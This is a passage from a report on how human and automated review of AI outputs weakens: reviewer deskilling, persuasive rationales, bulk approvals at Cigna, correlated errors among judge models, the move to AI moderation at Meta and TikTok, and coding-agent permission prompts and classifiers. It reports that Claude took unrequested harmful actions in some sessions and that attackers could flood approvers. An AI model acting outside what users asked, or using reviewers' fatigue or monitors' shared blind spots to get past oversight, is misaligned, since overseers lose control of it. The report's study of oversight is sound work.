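### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Attention can recover quickly once people have a reason to be careful, but a lost skill takes longer to rebuild. The best evidence on whether working with AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the large bowel. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen. A doctor who can no longer find polyps unaided is unlikely to notice one the software missed.

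Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without such software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. As Sánchez recounts, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

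The comparison was retrospective and not randomized, so something besides lost skill could explain the drop. For example, if doctors tended to use the software on higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for differences they had recorded and still found a decline, but they could not rule out seasonal effects or other trends. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts.

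*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 13 Norwegian doctors between 2021 and 2025, before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

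| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with fewer than about 1,000 earlier procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before receiving it, though some individual doctors got worse and others improved.

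These results are only partly reassuring. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also tested different conditions, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software while the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the software is removed. That would be little comfort to an organisation that has no plans to remove its AI system, because its reviewers would remain in the same position as the Polish doctors.

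In longer studies, the difficulty is that people improve with ordinary practice, which could hide some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after the software was introduced, and the strongest detectors kept improving. Outside medicine, Mansoor, in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, reports on researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real. The researchers concluded that relying too heavily on chatbots can weaken critical thinking. However, the participants were not professional reviewers, and four weeks is a short time in a job.

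To measure a declining catch rate directly, a study would have to plant software errors and count how many the same doctors caught from month to month. None of the colonoscopy studies did this. For now, the case that review decays over months rests on short experiments, the mixed results on skill, and reasoning like that in the previous section.

### Explanations that discourage checking

Many organisations have their AI systems explain each recommendation because they expect explanations to help reviewers spot faulty reasoning. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment, led from Harvard Business School, that tested this idea. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a competition for social-purpose projects. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language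 model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Adding rationales increased compliance further but did not improve decisions compared with bare recommendations. In a newer version of the paper, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only bare recommendations improved decisions. Rationales led to more rejections of entries that an expert panel would have advanced, apparently because evaluators read the rationale instead of checking the entry. The 2025 version had reported that both groups with AI did better than evaluators working alone, so the evidence that rationales are worse than no AI is weaker than the evidence that they don't improve on bare recommendations.

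The expert panel's judgments are also an imperfect benchmark, because nobody yet knows which of these early-stage projects will succeed. Each evaluator made about 13 decisions on average, too few to show whether people read rationales more critically, or stop reading them, after thousands of cases.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a similar result from a large experiment on classification tasks. Explanations written by a language model made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect predictions. Accuracy was about the same as with a bare prediction, however persuasive the researchers made the text. To raise the catch rate without causing new mistakes, explanations would have to increase reliance only on correct outputs, and they did not do so in these two experiments.

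### Quotas, bulk approval and one-sided forms

Reviewers also respond to what their software and managers make easy. Suppose a reviewer must finish 400 cases in an eight-hour shift, and each case takes a minute to check. Approving an output takes one click, but rejecting it requires a form that takes five minutes to fill in. Checking all the cases leaves 80 minutes, which is enough time for 16 rejections.

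If 2% of the outputs are wrong and, as before, the reviewer suspects 70% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, the reviewer will suspect about 25 outputs during the shift. The reviewer has to let nine of them pass or miss the target. If those nine are a random selection, the reviewer will flag about 44% of the errors instead of 70%. The records will not show the difference, because an error that someone suspected and let pass looks the same as one that nobody noticed.

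The form may have a good purpose, since a company needs to know why its staff disagree with the system and can use their reasons to correct the model. But if reviewers have to justify only disagreement, every objection takes extra time and exposes them to criticism, while a careless approval does neither. One answer is to require reasons for both. Sánchez cites a recommendation by Sokol, writing on medical ethics, that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, with a reason other than that the system produced it.

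Written reasons are weaker evidence of independent thought than they appear. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At several decision points, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the specialists' knowledge. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

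Neither option in that experiment was an error, so it measured how often people deferred, not how often they caught mistakes. It does suggest that if a company made reviewers justify their approvals while the system's rationale was on screen, many would write down that rationale in good faith.

Bulk approval lets a reviewer approve a list of 50 cases with one button, without opening any of them. This is reasonable if the reviewer has already examined each case. If the software does not require individual examination first, a busy reviewer can meet any quota, and the organisation can still truthfully report that a named person signed every decision.

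### Cigna's PxDx denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, gave its doctors a tool of this kind. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks claims against a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each one. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with an illness not listed for it, the software marks the claim for denial. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the marked claims went to Cigna's medical directors. According to former employees, the directors signed the denials in batches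 without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

Each month Cigna sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken the first director about 6,000 hours, roughly what 20 people work in two months. Cigna could tell from its own spreadsheets, without an audit, that these directors were handling more claims than any doctor could review individually.

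Saving that time was part of the purpose. Cigna recruited Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, in 2010, and his team built the system. He told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it simpler to pay cheaper claims. Muney said the system picked out only claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Some executives had doubts about its legality, but a former official who helped conceive it said Cigna's lawyers approved the idea.

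Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, received one of the denials, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the doctors who signed the denials would never have heard about most of their mistakes.

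Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers. Former Cigna doctors said the figures on the spreadsheet were denials, and a former executive pointed out that the company had previously paid such claims.

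Cigna has also said that PxDx is not AI. Former employees' description of it supports this, since matching two codes against a fixed list requires no machine learning. The distinction matters little for human review, because a doctor who signs 50 results without opening a file cannot catch an error, whether the results came from a list or a neural network.

In March 2025 a federal court in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed. At that stage a court asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

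The review in this case was thin by design, although the case is often taken as an example of human review fading away. In 2014, when Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it was paying every claim for that test without looking at the patient's file. It went ahead with the change, expecting it to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The software therefore did not replace careful human review of these claims. The records show signs of rubber-stamping, such as seconds spent per case, signatures in batches and impossible monthly totals, but not how attentive reviewers become inattentive. In a company where that was happening, review times would more likely shrink gradually from a plausible starting point.

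## When another model does the reviewing

An organisation whose reviewers approve cases in seconds may reasonably ask whether software would do better. An automated reviewer is a model that takes over checking from a person. It doesn't tire, it can examine every output, and it usually costs much less than a team of people. But it may share the blind spots of the model it checks, and the organisation can still describe the outputs as "reviewed" even though no person has checked them.

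### From checking every output to checking none

Software usually replaces reviewers in four stages. The table follows a hypothetical company that makes 100,000 decisions a month with an AI system.

| Stage | How review works | Outputs a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person checks every output | 100,000, before release |
| 2 | A model filters the outputs, and a person checks those it passes on | 20,000, before release |
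| 3 | The model approves or rejects every output, and a person audits a sample | 1,000, after release |
| 4 | The model approves or rejects every output, and another model audits a sample | None |

The company can write "every decision is reviewed" at all four stages, without editing its policy or its letters to customers, because the sentence does not name the reviewer. Its case-handling software may also mark each case "reviewed" whether a person or a model checked it.

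Each step has a sensible reason. At the first stage, people spend most of their time on easy cases, so a filter looks like a good use of a small team. *LLM Performance Predictors*, a 2026 study of content moderation, weighs the cost of a wrong decision against the cost of a human check. If a check costs 50 cents and a mistake costs the company $10, a check pays for itself whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If a manager decides that a mistake costs only $2, the cut-off rises to 25% and most of the human queue may disappear. This approach also relies on the model to flag its own likely errors. The study's method predicted such errors better than existing measures of uncertainty, but confident errors still get through.

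After some months of filtering, the company may find that its human reviewers nearly always agree with the model, and let the model decide alone. People then audit only a sample of outputs that have already gone out, so they can measure errors but not stop them. When the audit finds few errors, the company hands the audit to a model too.

A review can keep its name after AI replaces the people who did it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses what it calls privacy and integrity reviews to assess new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. According to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), people did almost all of this work until 2025, when the company planned to give it to AI. A product manager who hears that a feature has passed its privacy review can't tell from that whether a person or an AI assessed it.

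### Why two models fail together

Suppose that 2% of the company's outputs are wrong, or 2,000 a month, and that the automated reviewer catches 90% of errors in tests. If its failures are independent of the first model's, every error has the same 10% chance of getting past it, so 200 errors escape a month, or 0.2% of outputs.

Now suppose the reviewer is blind to half of the errors, because it shares the misconception behind them, and catches 90% of the others. All 1,000 of the first kind escape, along with 100 of the second, which makes 1.1% of outputs. In general:

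share of outputs that escape = error rate × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)]

Here *b* is the share of errors that the reviewer cannot detect, and *c* is its catch rate for the rest. The overall catch rate in the example is 45%, half the rate the tests showed. The company could easily have measured the wrong number, for instance by testing the reviewer on mistakes that staff invented or that an older model made.

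A model that audits the results may not reveal the problem. If the reviewer rejects no correct outputs, 99,100 outputs go out, and a 1% sample of them contains about 11 errors. An auditing model with the reviewer's blind spot can recognise about one of these, so it will report an error rate of roughly 0.1% instead of the true 1.1%. A person who catches 70% of errors would find about eight.

Models can share blind spots for several reasons. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point to overlapping training data and similar tuning methods and evaluation templates. Two models may also lack the same evidence. If a scan cuts off the last line of a form, which gave the applicant's income, a second model that reads the same scan will not find the figure either. Some cases are also hard enough that any two reviewers, including two people, will tend to fail on them.

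### How much models' errors overlap

Multiple-choice questions show whether two models picked the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer, as were those between accurate models, even from different developers.

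The overlap in models' errors can be greater in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Companies sometimes use a panel of models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. To test this, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

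effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. Hard cases explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

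Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, which is a debatable standard for ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth about two judges on a separate task with fixed right answers. Human panels were worth roughly four to six, although Kohli had to estimate this from pooled answers.

Newer models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. When one model was wrong, the chance that another was also wrong was about 60% (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated. A model that reviewed another's choices by making its own would therefore have caught about 40% of the errors,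 close to the 45% in the example above. This estimate is rough because each model made only about 30 errors, and the confidence interval for the correlation allows a catch rate from about 30% to a little over 50%.

Using a reviewer model from a different company does not reliably prevent shared errors. In the same experiment, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did. Small open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones but were right only about two thirds of the time, so an organisation may have to choose between an accurate reviewer and an independent one. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to more independent judges than the three leading models were, but it scored slightly lower, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

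Overlapping errors also distort the scores that models give each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that nine models acting as judges all gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a rival as 67% correct, although the rival had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small model had scored 41%. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. If a company replaces its main model with one that resembles the automated reviewer, the reported error rate may fall without any improvement in the outputs.

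Most of these experiments gave the judge little more than the question and the answers. A reviewer with separate evidence, such as a customer's payment records or the text of the relevant statute, could catch errors that both models would otherwise make. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends grounding models in sources rather than polling more models.

### Automated removal at YouTube and TikTok

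Large social media platforms have partly disclosed their shift from human to automated review. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers out of the office, YouTube announced that its software would remove more videos without human review. Its quarterly enforcement reports show that removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to about 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to about 325,000, and the share of appealed videos that YouTube reinstated rose from about 25% to about 50%.

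Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so anyone watching only the appeal rate would have seen little change. The share of appeals that succeeded was far more informative, but it reveals only wrongful removals, since nobody appeals when harmful material stays up. YouTube had decided to accept more wrongful removals to catch more harmful videos, and later in 2020 it brought back more human reviewers.

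TikTok's reduction looks more permanent. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In November 2026, TikTok was still replacing moderators with AI, and dismissed workers were fighting the cuts. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and said automated detection accounted for over 97% of them.

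That percentage supports TikTok's case less than it seems to. The remaining 3% could be more than five million videos in three months, and a former moderator told Elton that the material the software missed included child sexual exploitation and terrorism. The percentage would also rise if moderators found fewer harmful videos. Suppose software removes 97 videos for every three that moderators find. If TikTok halves the team and the moderators find half as many, the automated share rises to 98.5%, even though the software is no better and more of the harmful videos stay up.

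### Meta's handover in 2026

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules, once it had seen them "consistently perform better than our current methods", and would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies whose staff had reviewed posts for Meta. People would still review some content and keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

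Meta supported the plan with early test results. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, made over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

A company that announces such a plan is not withdrawing review quietly, at least at that point. But Meta gave no figure for how much human review would remain, and did not say how it would decide that a system was consistently better. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and of sparing staff from disturbing material. They also urged Meta to publish its test results and called for independent oversight of the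 change.

#### Half of human review requests

In June the Financial Times reported that large language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. It cited four people familiar with the matter, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. The Chinese summary dates the first half of the change to 2026, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. If The Decoder is right, much of the withdrawal happened quietly, before Meta announced it.

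Human review requests are presumably the cases that Meta's older software could not settle, so they make up a small share of all posts but probably include many of the difficult decisions. The label can also mislead, because a manager who counted "human review requests" each month could see a steady number while a model answered half of them.

Meta trained the new models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A model trained this way can reproduce the reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgment. Employees told the Financial Times that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism and denied the report's suggestion that it was automating moderation to help pay for its AI investments,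 though the change could save it billions of dollars a year.

#### Appeals and "skeleton teams"

In July, The New York Times described some of the people affected. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. An automated process rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and allowed no further review. More than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to let a person handle appeals.

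Meta replied that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. That answers the charge against the new models but not the complaint about appeals. In March, Meta had said that people would play a key role in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. A "key role" could mean that a person decides each appeal or only that people designed the process, so Hanson's experience does not clearly break the promise.

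In November employees told the Guardian that moderators were working in "skeleton teams". Summaries of its report differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams were left with two thirds or half of their former staff, whereas *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two thirds. One employee tried to contact particular teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Others said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

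The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first six months of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That is about six times the 2025 monthly rate, but some of the rise may come from more people reporting takedowns to the group.

Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal. Meta had given the same two figures in June and July, although by June it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The new model may perform as well as the old one, or the figures may come from earlier tests. Outsiders can't tell which without the dates and methods of the tests.

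### Better than which people?

Meta's claim could be true. The case for automated review is strongest where human review is already poor, as in the heart-sound trial or Cigna's bulk denials. A model can review the last case of the day as thoroughly as the first, and it can combine signals that look harmless on their own. In Meta's example, a login from a new location followed by a changed password and an edited profile suggests a stolen account.

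A model that reviews every output may miss fewer errors than people who review only some, even if the model has a blind spot. In the example above, the automated reviewer catches 45% of the 2,000 errors, so 1,100 escape. In the report's opening example, attentive people reviewed only a fifth of the outputs, and 1,734 errors escaped. On these figures, the company does better with the model, and better still if it keeps its people to check some of what the model approves.

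Independent studies of moderation have reported less favorable results for models. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that professional reviewers were still more accurate than the models of the time, especially on nuanced cases. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that fully automated moderation would either remove a great deal of acceptable content or miss much of the hate speech in every language tested. GPT-5.1 found most of the hate speech only by flagging many posts that were merely offensive. However, models were good at ranking posts for people to check. In a simulation, about 1,000 moderators working from such a ranking greatly reduced the hate speech that German users would see, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators. These results don't refute Meta's figures, because the researchers tested different systems on different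 content.

An average mistake rate can hide the failures that employees describe. Suppose people make mistakes in 5% of decisions in every language, while a model makes mistakes in 4% of decisions in English and 5.75% in other languages. If 80% of decisions are in English, the model's average is 4.35%. That is 13% fewer mistakes than people make, but speakers of other languages face 15% more. If the platform also makes twice as many decisions at this lower average rate, it makes 74% more mistakes in total.

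Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, found that gpt-5.4-mini had a competitive overall score but left nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged, while a small Llama model tended to flag everything. A platform that wants fewer complaints about wrongful removals might prefer a model that misses harmful posts, but the people those posts target would not.

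A company needs an independently measured human baseline before it can say that a model reviews better than people. The reviewers in the comparison should have the time and training that the company promises, because almost any model will look good beside a contractor who has only seconds to judge a post. The reviewers and the model should judge the same randomly chosen cases without access to each other's answers. A separate panel then has to determine the right answers, including for cases where the reviewers and the model agree, because both may have made the same mistake. If the model was trained on reviewers' past decisions, the company should not use such decisions as the answer key, because errors the model copied from reviewers would be scored as correct.

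Using models as the panel brings back the problem of shared errors, and can make weak evidence look strong. If ten models vote on 100 cases, the company has 1,000 votes but only 100 cases. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly used a panel of models to compare two sets of responses on one type of question. They found a significant difference in 79% of the comparisons when they treated every vote as independent evidence, but in only 52% when they counted cases instead.

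A model with a lower error rate than human reviewers may still treat some people worse, because it makes errors on the same cases every time. Someone whom one careless human reviewer rejects may succeed with the next. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but any whom the models all misjudged in the same way had no other firm to apply to. Similarly, a user who appeals one model's decision to a second model may find that it makes the same error.

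A company also has to repeat the comparison whenever the model or the content changes, so it needs people who can still do the work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the amount of verified data needed by more than half. With such a judge, a company that would otherwise need 1,000 human-checked cases to estimate its error rate would still need at least 500.

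## How AI agents and AI-written code move from step-by-step approval to standing permission

An AI agent carries out a long series of actions, and anyone who wants to check each one beforehand has to answer a request every time. By comparison, a reviewer has only one result to judge when an insurer's software rejects a claim. Users and companies soon look for ways to answer fewer of an agent's requests.

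Agents act through tool calls, which are instructions from the model to run a command, edit a file, send an email or do something else outside the conversation. The program that runs the agent checks each call against its permission settings. If no setting covers the call, the program pauses and prompts the user, who can typically allow the call once, refuse it, or allow it and turn off prompts for calls of that kind. The last option creates a standing permission, which is approval given once for a whole class of future actions.

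Most of the evidence on these prompts comes from programmers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through its public interface.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Neither number proves carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do object to some things. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and the rejection rate for plans does not show how many dangerous commands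 users approve.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Every dangerous command reached a person, but only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

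The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so engineers working on a company's live servers might do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways other than fatigue.

Attackers can also exploit habitual approval. According to an essay on HackerNoon, the security organisation OWASP has warned that an attacker could flood reviewers with harmless requests and then slip in a harmful one.

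### One click, many actions

In the same essay's example, 50 agents each make 20 tool calls an hour, generating up to 1,000 approval requests an hour. The table shows three ways to handle them, assuming a careful check takes one minute. An allow-list is a list of calls the program may run without approval.

| Arrangement | Requests an hour | Reviewers needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every call | 1,000 | 17 | 100% |
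| An allow-list covers nine calls in ten | 100 | 2 | 10% |
| Full automatic approval | 0 | 0 | 0% |

One person reviewing all 1,000 requests would have 3.6 seconds for each. The middle arrangement may well stop more harm. Suppose the 100 calls that still reach a person include 80% of the harmful ones, and careful reviewers catch 70% of those. They would stop 56% of all harmful calls, about four times the 13.6% they would stop if they reviewed every call at the testers' catch rate. If the allow-list is badly drawn and only 10% of the harmful calls reach a person, they would stop 7%.

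Claude Code users tend to write broad allow-lists. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule exempting some shell commands from approval, including 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed any command to an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic regards these two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent because a Python script can delete or upload files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts. A company could therefore have a policy that engineers approve their agents' commands while settings on the engineers' own machines exempt nearly all of them.

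#### When the supplier changes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode a classifier model checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Auto mode also ignores the broadest allow-rules while running. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which delegates final approval to a separate reviewer agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

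In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People refused six (5%) of the 116 that it let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the total only to 943. People refused a larger share, 15%, of the commands the classifier blocked, which suggests that some commands are hard for both people and the classifier to catch. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often either check stops harmless work.

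Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The independent developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

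Anthropic announced the change, but a customer could still stop manual approval without its own clients knowing. Suppose a small software firm on a team plan has told its clients that an engineer approves every command its agents run. That statement could have become false in August, with only a notice on the engineers' screens, unless the firm or its engineers had already chosen another default. The firm's systems might well be safer, but its clients would still be relying on a check that no longer happened. Anthropic left auto mode optional for enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review the change.

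### Do experienced users watch instead?

Standing permission would matter less if people kept watching their agents and stepped in when needed. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 study that experienced users do something like this. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

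Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they check its actions in advance, while experienced users let it work and intervene when something goes wrong. It interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

The figures are compatible with users paying less attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that someone was following the work. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 19% because users had enough help already, wanted to take over the next step or changed the task. A user who comes back from lunch and finds an agent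 stuck may interrupt it without having watched it work. Claude itself assigned these reasons, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking them against the conversations.

Anthropic could test its explanation by checking its records for how often users interrupt in each mode. If those rates stayed fixed and experience only raised the share of automatic sessions from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others to produce the overall rise from 5% to 9%. This assumes that sessions in both modes have about the same number of turns. Anthropic could also follow the same people over time, because users who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the start.

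The most useful evidence would be how often people interrupt when the agent is making a mistake. If experienced users interrupt 40% of turns that contain a harmful action and 8% of other turns, they are evidently watching. If they interrupt 9% of both, they are no more likely to stop a harmful turn than a harmless one. An interruption also has to come before the damage is done, such as before the agent deletes a database. Researchers could measure this directly by planting a dangerous action in automatic sessions, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts.

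*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the developers it studied did little real-time monitoring of their software agents. They mostly reviewed the finished work, but also tried to prevent problems by configuring the agent and planning with it before it started. This preparation can be valuable, and may partly explain why users reject so many plans. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats advance steering, live monitoring and later audits as necessary together because each has limits. Agents can act across many systems at once, so a small error may spread before anyone reviews the result.

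### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Reviewing finished work protects people only if the reviewer can find what is wrong with it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this ability with 36 participants who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. In a billing task, for example, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

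Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
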